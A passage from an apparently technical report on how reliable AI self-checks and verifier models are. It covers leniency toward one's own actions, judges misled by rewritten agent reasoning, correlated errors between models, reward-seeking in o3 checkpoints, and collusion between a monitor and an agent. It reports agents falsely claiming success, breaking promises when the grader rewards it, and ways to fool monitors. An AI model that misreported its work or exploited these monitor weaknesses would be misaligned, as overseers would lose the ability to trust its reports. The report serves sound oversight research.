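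### How often models accept their own wrong steps

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison of models judging their own and each other's work in *Hard2Verify*. They gave 80 recent competition problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Fifty-two annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labelled each of the 1,860 steps, and every label went through three rounds of review. A step counted as correct only if it was both right and sufficiently justified. A step that relied on an earlier error counted as incorrect even if its own logic was sound. The annotators labelled 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect.

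The three models then labelled the same steps. Each cell below gives the share of correct steps the checker accepted, followed by the share of incorrect steps it accepted.

| Checker | Steps by Claude Sonnet 4 | Steps by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Steps by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% / 38.3% | 98.9% / 75.1% | 98.5% / 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.6% / 19.5% | 92.9% / 25.4% | 85.1% / 21.6% |
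| GPT-5 | 94.3% / 19.5% | 92.1% / 26.0% | 96.2% / 20.6% |

These figures show little sign that models overlook errors because the errors are their own. GPT-5 accepted 20.6% of its own wrong steps, between its rates for the other two models' wrong steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on its own errors, but GPT-5 missed them at almost the same rate, so they were probably just hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about three-quarters of the stronger models' errors but caught its own much more often.

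A checker is less likely to accept a whole faulty solution than the single-step rates suggest, because it only has to catch one wrong step to reject the solution. Across all three authors, GPT-5 accepted 6% of the faulty solutions and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 41%. Locating the first error was harder, and GPT-5 did so in 63% of the faulty solutions.

The problem persists in more recent models. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models could judge 888 undergraduate- and doctoral-level proofs that models had written and experts had labelled.

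| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% |

The researchers kept proofs on which a checking model wavered, so these miss rates are probably higher than they would be on routine work. They also don't separate a model's own proofs from those of others. Still, a model that writes proofs well may not judge them well. Only 2% of GPT-5.5's own failed proofs had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument, but these made up 22% of the errors it missed as a checker. When it rejected a valid proof, it was nearly always too strict about conventional omissions or notation.

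Repeating a check helps less than one might expect. Kong and colleagues also trained a specialised checker, which accepted 23% of invalid proofs in a single pass. When they ran it eight times, all eight passes accepted 15% of the invalid proofs, which would be very unlikely if its mistakes were independent from one pass to the next. Pandit and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts barely improved a small model's checking, while letting it reason for longer helped considerably.

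### Leniency towards one's own actions

Other experiments do find that models favour their own work. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written, and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this preference isn't necessarily a bias, because a stronger model may have written the better answer. They therefore kept the item being judged the same and changed only how it appeared in the conversation.

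In one condition, a user gave the model a code patch in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In another, the patch appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. The researchers tested ten models on code, computer use and leaks of confidential email.

For code, the ratings could be compared with real test results. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its own previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Ratings rose most for broken patches, where leniency does the most harm. In a test with planted malicious instructions, models were up to five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when they had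 just written it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

Telling a model who had written the patch typically changed the score by less than half a point on the ten-point scale. The leniency came from where the patch appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the patch. More reasoning did not consistently reduce it. The effect of position may explain why *Hard2Verify* found so little leniency, since its instructions presented every solution as "a solution", whoever had written it.

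An operator can easily avoid this problem by copying the action into a new conversation and asking the model to check it there. Otherwise, the operator may never notice the problem, because developers usually test checkers on fixed examples that other models or people wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the formats that had produced leniency scored 0.99 again. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple interactions, so the size of the effect in an agent's long working sessions is unknown.

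Models may also find it harder to repair their own errors than errors from elsewhere. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of several open-weight models. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models still reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though their written reasoning never corrected the slip. When the models made the error themselves, their final answer was right at most 11% of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the inserted slips mostly fell on problems the models could solve, while their own errors arose on problems they found hard. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) avoids this problem by using identical errors. According to Khullar and colleagues, it found that models corrected errors from an outside source but failed to correct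 the same errors in their own output.

### What a passed self-check is worth

Suppose that an agent's answers are right 70% of the time, and that its self-check passes 93% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The numbers are illustrative, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's acceptance rates in *AdvancedMathBench* were almost the same. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is right once it has passed:

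P(right | pass) = g·a / [g·a + (1 − g)·m] = 0.651 / (0.651 + 0.150) ≈ 0.81

Of 1,000 answers, 651 right ones and 150 wrong ones would pass. A pass should therefore raise a relying party's confidence from 70% to only about 81%. A failure is more informative and should lower confidence from 70% to about 25%, because only 49 of the 199 answers that fail are right.

The miss rate, the share of wrong answers a check passes, is the main limit on how much a pass raises confidence. With Claude Opus 4.8's rates from the same test, a pass would raise confidence from 70% to 78%. With GPT-5.5's rates, it would raise confidence to 87%, even though GPT-5.5 rejects a fifth of valid proofs. A check that passes 93% of right answers would have to lower its miss rate to about 11% to raise confidence from 70% to 95%.

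Now suppose the agent discards every answer that fails and tries again until one passes. If each attempt is independent, 81% of the delivered answers will be right instead of 70%, and the agent will need about a quarter more attempts. The gain shrinks if the agent has misunderstood the problem, because it will keep producing wrong answers until one passes.

Every answer the agent delivers has passed its check, so a note marked "checked and passed" doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Someone who already knows that 81% of the delivered answers are right, and becomes more confident after reading the note, is counting the same evidence twice, because the 81% already covers only answers that passed.

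*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can prove research-level results in theoretical computer science, separates these two uses of checking. A system may check and revise its proof internally, but its own verdict never counts towards its score. Three separate runs of GPT-5.5 are given only the problem and the final proof, and at least two must pass it. When GPT-5.5 also wrote the proof, the model is still judging its own work, but in a new context and outside the prover's control. One of the benchmark's creators inspected ten such proofs that had passed, and all ten were correct. This is encouraging, but even if a fifth of all accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no wrong proofs about one time in nine.

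A self-check is worth running to improve work when rejecting a good answer does little harm and the answer contains enough information to reveal its errors. It becomes evidence for someone else only if the operator's software runs it in a new conversation, with instructions the agent can't edit, and records how many attempts came before the pass. Anyone relying on the check also needs to know how often it misses errors in that agent's real output. Even in a new conversation, the model may still have the misunderstanding that caused the original error, and other models may share it.

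In the server example, a fresh copy that receives the usage figures and the server's identifier could detect that they don't match. If it receives only the sentence "appears unused", it has nothing to check, and its approval should not change anyone's confidence.

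## What does a second model catch when it checks an agent's evidence?

An operator can have a separate verifier model check the agent's evidence instead of asking the agent to check itself. The verifier has not spent an hour pursuing a savings target, so it has no unfinished task to bias its check. It can receive records the agent did not write, such as usage figures fetched directly from AWS. It can also examine every action, which people do badly.

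Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions, while Anthropic's model-based classifier caught 89%. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly.

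*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar checker for OpenAI's Codex agent. A separate agent approves or denies any action that would reach outside the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex may work freely. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks. Miss rates are more useful than the approval rate for judging the reviewer, since one that approved everything would score 100%. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives Anthropic's figures for its own classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary requests.

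### What the verifier gets to see

Verifiers differ most in what they can see. The table applies four designs to the server deletion.

| The verifier sees | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The final report | A report that contradicts itself or the request | Any error the report leaves out |
| The report and the agent's reasoning | A guess presented as a fact, or a motive the agent wrote down | A false statement that appears in both |
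| The full tool record | Usage figures for the wrong server, or no check behind "nothing else broke" | The payroll job, if the agent never looked for it |
| The results of its own tests | The payroll job, or another system that depends on the server | Anything outside its access, or anything the deletion has already destroyed |

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading the first design's results can be. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-support desk, wrote a script that handled refunds correctly, then changed one step at a time to create 300 faulty runs. In 200 of them the final reply stayed exactly the same, as when the agent issued the right refund but skipped the required eligibility check.

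A small model (Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters) given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs equally often, as one would expect, because their text was the same. Mohammadi subtracts the flag rate on the correct runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones and calls the result paired discrimination, which was zero here. An operator told that a verifier "catches 60% of faults" also needs to know how often it flags the same work done properly.

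When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. However, these were single, artificial faults. In another 60 episodes, a language model ran the desk in place of the script, and a rule-based checker found 13 faulty episodes. The judge that checked each step flagged only 6 of them. In the other 7, the language model had stopped early with a reply that read as if the issue had been resolved.

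### Judges that believe the agent

An agent's reasoning can reveal a bad motive, so there is good reason to show it to a verifier. But the agent writes that reasoning itself, and the verifier may give it more weight than better evidence.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests whether changing an agent's reasoning alone can change a judge model's verdict. It covers 800 recorded runs by web-browsing agents and nine models acting as judges. The researchers rewrote the agent's reasoning at each step but left its actions and the screenshots unchanged, so any change in the verdict came from the rewritten text. In one run, the agent had clicked the wrong check-in date for a hotel. When the rewritten reasoning stated that the date was correct, the judge changed its verdict from failure to success, even though it still had the screenshots.

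False claims of progress had the largest effect, raising the share of failed runs that GPT-4o accepted by about 27 percentage points. Tone changes that added no claims typically raised acceptance by 5 to 10 points. Judges that scored about equally well on honest reasoning differed considerably in how easily the rewritten reasoning misled them, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this weakness.

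The researchers tried several remedies:

- Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning cut the effect from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.
- Giving the judge a list of requirements to check helped some models, but less consistently.
- Taking a majority of many verdicts, or letting the judge reason for longer, reduced the effect without removing it.
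- Withholding the reasoning altogether removed the opportunity for manipulation, but judges then recognised fewer real successes. For o4-mini the loss was about 13 points.

The researchers conclude that these remedies mostly made judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from invented progress.

Confident language at the end of a run seems to have a similar effect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service work in which a database shows whether the agent completed the task. Five judge models tried to separate false claims of success from true ones, under five sets of instructions. None reached an AUROC of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the judges scored runs that ended in confident language 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" on a 0-to-1 scale than runs that admitted failure, whether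 or not the agent had completed the task.

That gap is only a correlation. Removing the agent's closing message is a more direct test, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.52. Removing everything the agent said, leaving only the user's requests and the tool outputs, gave 0.61 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4o. Even then, the judges did poorly at working out from the tool outputs whether the task was done, so confident language was only part of the problem. These judges are all more than a year old, and current models may do better.

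A simple classifier trained on word patterns in labelled runs reached 0.83. When reviewers could look at only 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half its alarms were false, and its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It detects wording typical of false successes, which helps an operator choose which runs to review but doesn't establish what happened in any one run.

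Anthropic takes the most drastic approach with its Claude Code classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own words or the tool outputs. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. In the server example, the classifier would see a request to cut costs and a command to delete a server, so it could check whether the request covered the deletion. It could not check whether the server was idle, because the usage figures are in the tool outputs. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* instead receives the planned action and recent context.

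### Checking a report against the record

A verifier that reads the full record can check the report against it claim by claim. Yang and colleagues, whose labelled reports from everyday coding work supplied the estimate of how common false claims are, also built a detector that does this, called FaithDetector. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and uses their taxonomy of false claims as a guide to what to look for. It splits a report into checkable claims, compares each with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and returns a verdict with the supporting excerpts and reasons.

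For the baseline, the same model was given the same report and records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The final comparison included 409 of the 419 natural reports with usable inputs, and those 409 contained 2,356 claims.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 (average score across true and false claims) | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| False claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
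| Alarms that were right | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unflagged claims that were faithful | 96.67% | 90.20% |

These rates imply that about 80% of all the claims were faithful, compared with 90% of those that passed the plain request and 97% of those that passed FaithDetector. These are good results for a check that needs no access to the original system.

The records can't explain the difference, since both methods had them. Yang and colleagues did not test either method without the records, but some claims are impossible to judge from the report alone. One agent reported that it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but the saved code showed a "Load more" button. Only FaithDetector flagged the mismatch; the plain request missed it. The taxonomy may have helped, but FaithDetector also included instructions to judge every claim and cite evidence, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects.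 With the plain request, the model may have skipped some claims because it wasn't told to go through them all.

FaithDetector can also be too strict. In one case, an agent reported that installing a software package had created a particular file. The annotators accepted the claim because the file was absent beforehand and the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had confirmed the file was there. In the server example, FaithDetector should flag "nothing else broke" if no tool call had examined another system. It would have no grounds to flag "appears unused" if the agent had read the right figures but never learned about payroll.

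### Verifiers that run their own tests

A verifier has to look at the server to find the payroll job. Several recent systems give verifiers this kind of access, and it usually makes them more accurate. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read an application's internal state agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model that read the agent's reasoning and actions agreed on 95. *VeriCUA* (2026) has a model explore the application before writing checks. On a set of Android tasks, it accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for a visual judge and 16.9% for scripts written without exploring the application first. It left 18% of cases undecided, and counting those as failures helps keep the 7.7% figure low.

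*Veritas* (2026) describes a customer-service run in which the agent should have verified the customer's identity. One generated verifier accepted the run because a date of birth appeared in the conversation. Another checked the database, found no record of an identity check, and rejected the run. Such strictness can also lead verifiers to reject valid solutions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the verifiers that Veritas generated accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

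A verifier that looks only at the final state can also misjudge a run. *EnvOpt* (2026) compares two runs in which a tool had refused to deliver some audio clips. One agent reported this truthfully and the other claimed that delivery was complete, but both received full marks because the verifier never compared their replies with what had happened. *Agent World Model* (2026) therefore combines the final state with the log of the agent's calls. In one of its cases, an agent created a duplicate calendar event and added a session to the wrong copy. The log looked fine because every call had succeeded, and only the database showed that the real event had not changed. In another case, the database looked the same before and after the run, so the verifier needed the log to tell that the agent had succeeded.

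### From claims to a verdict

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides testing among six language-model roles and leaves the final verdict to an ordinary program. The verifier starts with the task, the log, the agent's answer and a copy of the files the agent left behind, and proceeds in five steps.

1. An extractor breaks the agent's account into separate claims and records which claims depend on which. A program links claims about past actions to specific log entries. The extractor finishes before any test runs, so results can't influence its list.
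2. A compiler turns each claim into obligations, which are conditions φ₁ to φₙ meant to satisfy (φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) ⇒ claim. For the final claim, that the task is done, it sees only the task and a description of the starting state. The agent therefore can't narrow the goal to whatever it managed to achieve. A critic looks for a case in which every condition holds but the claim is false, or the claim is true but a condition fails, and the compiler repairs the list.
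3. One model proposes a test for each obligation, and another runs it on the captured files.
4. A reviewer decides whether the test was adequate and properly run. It also notes whether the evidence comes from the agent's log or from the delivered files, because the log can't settle a condition about the files.
5. The program combines the results. A claim is "verified" only if every condition holds, and one conclusive failure of a required condition refutes it. A crashed test never counts as a pass, and an intermediate claim can't rank higher than the weakest claim it depends on.

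In the server example, a good compiler would add the condition that no scheduled job runs there, and the agent's log could not show that this condition was met. A compiler that left out the condition would produce a clean certificate for a harmful deletion. The tests would also have to run before the deletion, or on a saved copy, because the command destroys the evidence.

Sun and colleagues evaluated the system on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 89 tasks. The verifier had to pick the best run for each task. On 53 tasks the choice made no difference, because all five runs had passed or all five had failed.

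| Verifier | Tasks credited, of 89 | Where the choice mattered, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judge, GPT-5.6-luna | 74 | 24 |
| Transcript judge, strongest published version (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | About 78 | About 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, GPT-5.6-luna | 80 | 30 |
| Best possible choice | 86 | 36 |

The gain is six tasks over a transcript judge that uses the same model, but only about two over the strongest published judge. A tie for first place also earned credit if any tied run had passed, which may favour a system that gives a few broad verdicts over one that gives finely graded scores. Certifying a run took tens of minutes, while producing one took about three minutes.

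The second model, or verifier, may be most useful for the evidence it keeps when it rejects something. In one task, the agent had to write a fast program to find a matrix's dominant eigenvector, a vector v that the matrix A only stretches, so that Av = λv for some number λ. For 2×2 matrices with top row (a, b), the agent used the shortcut v = (b, λ − a), which is correct in exact arithmetic. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found a matrix for which λ and a, both about −5.4 × 10²³, were so close that the computer stored them as the same number. The shortcut then gave v = (−1, 0) after scaling. The second entry of Av was 0.53 and that of λv was 0, so Av did not equal λv. The program had received full marks on the benchmark, which tested correctness on one random matrix of each size.

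Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. That seems a strong term for a rounding error on such large numbers, although the agent kept the shortcut even after its own stress test had shown it fail on a 2×2 matrix. The saved matrix lets anyone rerun the failure without trusting the verifier. A "verified" verdict is harder to check, because a sceptic who reruns every test still has to decide whether they were the right tests.

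The system chose wrongly on six of the 36 tasks. In two it rejected the only good run because it read a task requirement too literally, and in two it could not run the decisive tests. In the other two it marked a failed run as verified after comparing the result with something the agent had produced, so the check still relied on the agent's own evidence. For example, one agent had repaired a database, and the verifier used the repaired database as the standard for judging the repair.

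### Another model or other evidence?

No experiment here fully separates the two sources of a verifier's value, but several keep the model the same and change something else. In Mohammadi's experiment, the model detected none of the hidden faults when it saw only the reply, even when told to check each step. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, paired discrimination rose to 0.69. When it saw every step and was told to check them, paired discrimination reached 1. FaithDetector's gain came from changing the instructions and procedure while keeping the model and records the same. Sun and colleagues' six extra tasks came from a different procedure and access to the delivered files.

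The verifier can sometimes rely on evidence the agents already have, because they ignore much of it. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A fresh copy of the agent's own model, told to look for contradictions, might have found some of this evidence.

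Changing the model helped in more limited ways. Mohammadi's smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of 400 runs, faulty or not, so a verifier needs a certain level of ability. When Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6-luna with GPT-5.6-terra on selected tasks, the new model stopped treating one agent's own ranking of documents as proof that the ranking was right, but it still accepted the repaired database. Both models come from the same family, so the comparison provides little evidence about what a different developer's model would add.

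Most of the measured benefit therefore comes from better evidence and from instructions to use it. An operator should choose a copy of the agent's own model that can list the server's scheduled jobs over a rival company's model that can only read the agent's words "appears unused". A different model is worth adding when its errors differ from the agent's, but a model from another company may still make the same errors.

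## When do the agent and its checker accept the same falsehood?

Suppose a verifier model approves the deletion of the payroll server. The relying party sees only the approval, but the agent and its checker could have come to accept the same falsehood in three ways:

- They may have a common blind spot. Both treat a server that has been quiet for two weeks as unused, and neither considers jobs that run once a month.
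- Training may have rewarded the agent whenever the verifier approved, so that it now tends to write whatever this verifier passes.
- The verifier may recognise that the server is in use and approve the deletion anyway. This is collusion.

Blind spots need no intent on either side, and researchers have measured them far more thoroughly than training pressure or collusion.

### How often two checks fail together

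Two checkers have correlated errors if they tend to be wrong on the same cases. Let m be the miss rate of each checker, and let r be the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, one checker's misses say nothing about the other's, and if r is 1, both miss exactly the same cases. The probability that both accept a false justification is

P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each checker misses 10% of false justifications, two independent checkers both miss 1%. If r is 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, so the second checker catches less than half of the first one's misses instead of nine-tenths.

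Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for checkers with different miss rates:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checkers must both approve a claim, the share of falsehoods they both accept can't exceed the miss rate of the better checker. Adding a second checker therefore can't let more falsehoods through, though it may catch almost none that the first one missed.

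Correlation does more damage when one of the two models is the agent itself. Suppose the agent and the verifier each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions about servers wrongly, again with a correlation of 0.5. Both are wrong on 5.5% of the questions, so the verifier would pass 55% of the agent's errors despite being right on 90% of questions overall. For this reason, Han (2026) argues in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that a verifier's miss rate has to be measured on the agent's own errors, not on planted errors or another model's.

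Adding more checks of the same sort helps less and less. Han considers a case where half of all answers are right, and each check passes every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. After five independent checks, 99.8% of the surviving answers would be right. If the checks have a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% would be right, and even ten checks raise that only to 98.2%. Early checks remove the obvious errors, so the errors left for later checks have already got past a similar checker. Some errors may pass every check. If 70% of answers are right and 5% of the wrong ones always pass, no number of checks can make more than 97.9% of the approved answers right.

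### Which models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

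Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Accurate models also agreed on errors more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Some of the overlap has no known explanation. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them.

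These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of r. But they matter for a verifier that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's, since it will approve a wrong answer that matches its own.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble theirs, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. A judge's preference for its own answers therefore extends to those of similar models. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable.

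More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked several groups of models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with the answer key for 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
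| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

The three judges from rival companies made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives a similar result. Two judges with an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on 4.8% of the pairs, about seven times the 0.64% expected by chance.

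*Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes a model's individual errors faster than the errors it shares with other models. This could make models' errors more correlated as the models become more capable. Suppose two models fail on the same 2% of cases, and each also fails independently on 10% of the rest. The correlation between their errors is 0.15. If progress cuts the individual failures to 1%, the correlation rises to 0.66, but the share of cases on which both fail falls from 3% to 2%. Two strong models with highly correlated errors therefore shouldn't count as two independent opinions, but the high correlation doesn't mean that they let more falsehoods through than two weak ones.

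Faulty answer keys could also produce some of the correlation. If the key is wrong, accurate judges will all disagree with it, and such cases make up a larger share of the apparent errors when judges make few real ones. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly corrupting up to 10% of the key hardly changed the correlation among their open-weight judges, but this may not hold for judges with 92% accuracy. On numerical estimation questions, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.65 between small models' errors. An audit of the key flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' average errors only slightly, so faulty answers were not the main cause there.

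Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems they all attempted, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small number, the plausible range for the true rate is wide, from 3% to 8%.

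The evidence is less uniform for work by agents. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of such work. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Whether this is more than chance depends on how often each checker was wrong. If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all errors made by either checker, two independent checkers would overlap by 18% if each was wrong 30% of the time, and by 5% if each was wrong 10% of the time. The errors also include rejections of good work. GPT-5.4 was often too strict on coding tasks, and differences in strictness reduce the overlap without showing that one checker would catch bad work that another accepted.

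### Training an agent to satisfy its checker

A verifier's miss rate can rise even if the verifier doesn't change. Suppose it misses 2% of an agent's crude falsehoods and 82% of its subtle ones, and 90% of the agent's falsehoods are crude. The overall miss rate is then 10%. If training rewards the agent for each approval, subtle falsehoods earn reward far more often than crude ones, so the agent will produce more of them. If it eventually produces only subtle falsehoods, the miss rate will be 82%, and the operator's original figure of 10% will be badly out of date. This can happen even if the agent has no plan to deceive.

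One response is to keep training the verifier as well. In a prover-verifier game, one model writes solutions and another learns to judge them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect ones it would accept. As they repeated this cycle, the verifiers became harder to fool and the helpful provers became more accurate.

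The training also made human checkers working under time pressure more accurate at judging the helpful provers' solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Training against a checker can therefore make a justification easier to check, provided the reward also depends on the truth, which requires problems with known answers. An operator with no independent record of which servers were in use can reward the agent only for approvals, and a person reviewing the results in a hurry may be no safeguard.

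An agent might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Ordinary tests can't easily detect it, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty.

The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a coding task it could complete only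 by breaking that promise.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise: grader said to reward finished tasks | Broke its promise: grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. A test that gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports produced a similar pattern. The researchers also compared versions from four stages of the run on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices between users, leadership and the law changed much less, so the trend probably wasn't just a growing tendency to follow the invented documents.

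The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, and all four versions came from a single run. Højmark and colleagues tested intermediate versions of o3, not the released model, and did not measure how often a verifier accepted a false report. Their results still weaken the argument for trusting an agent because it has been honest under a particular verifier. That record may reflect what the verifier rewards and may not carry over to claims the verifier doesn't check.

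### When a checker covers for the agent

*Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion as a monitor recognising misbehaviour and reporting it as acceptable. By this definition, a verifier colludes if it identifies the payroll job and still approves the deletion, but has only made an error if it never thought of payroll. The paper shows that developers can train a model to approve a copy's misconduct, so collusion is possible, but this result doesn't indicate how often it arises in ordinary use.

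Economists have long studied why a human inspector might do the same. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published as an article in 1986) set out the standard model. A principal owns the business, an agent does the work, and a supervisor reports on the agent. The agent knows how easy the job is, but the principal sees only the output. If the job is easy, the agent can reach the expected output with little effort, unless the supervisor reveals how easy it is. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of this and sometimes finds nothing, and can hide proof but can't forge it. When the proof would hurt the agent, the agent has a reason to pay the supervisor to report finding nothing.

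In a simplified version, let G be what the agent gains from the supervisor's silence, and w the reward that the principal pays for proof. A secret payment is awkward to make and to hide, so let k be the fraction of its value that reaches the supervisor. The agent will pay at most G, which is worth kG to the supervisor. A side deal therefore pays when

kG > w

and the principal can deter it by making w at least kG. Suppose a human administrator will lose a $1,000 bonus if an inspector reports that the payroll server is in use, and each secret dollar is worth 80 cents to the inspector. A reward of $800 for proof removes the reason for a deal. The principal could instead cut the bonus, which reduces G but also weakens the administrator's incentive to save money. Either way, the threat of collusion makes supervision more expensive.

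The reward works because the supervisor can't invent proof. If it could, the reward would encourage false accusations. A verifier model can write a plausible objection to almost anything, so an operator who trains it to find faults should reward only faults that somebody can reproduce, such as a scheduled job that appears when another program lists the server's tasks.

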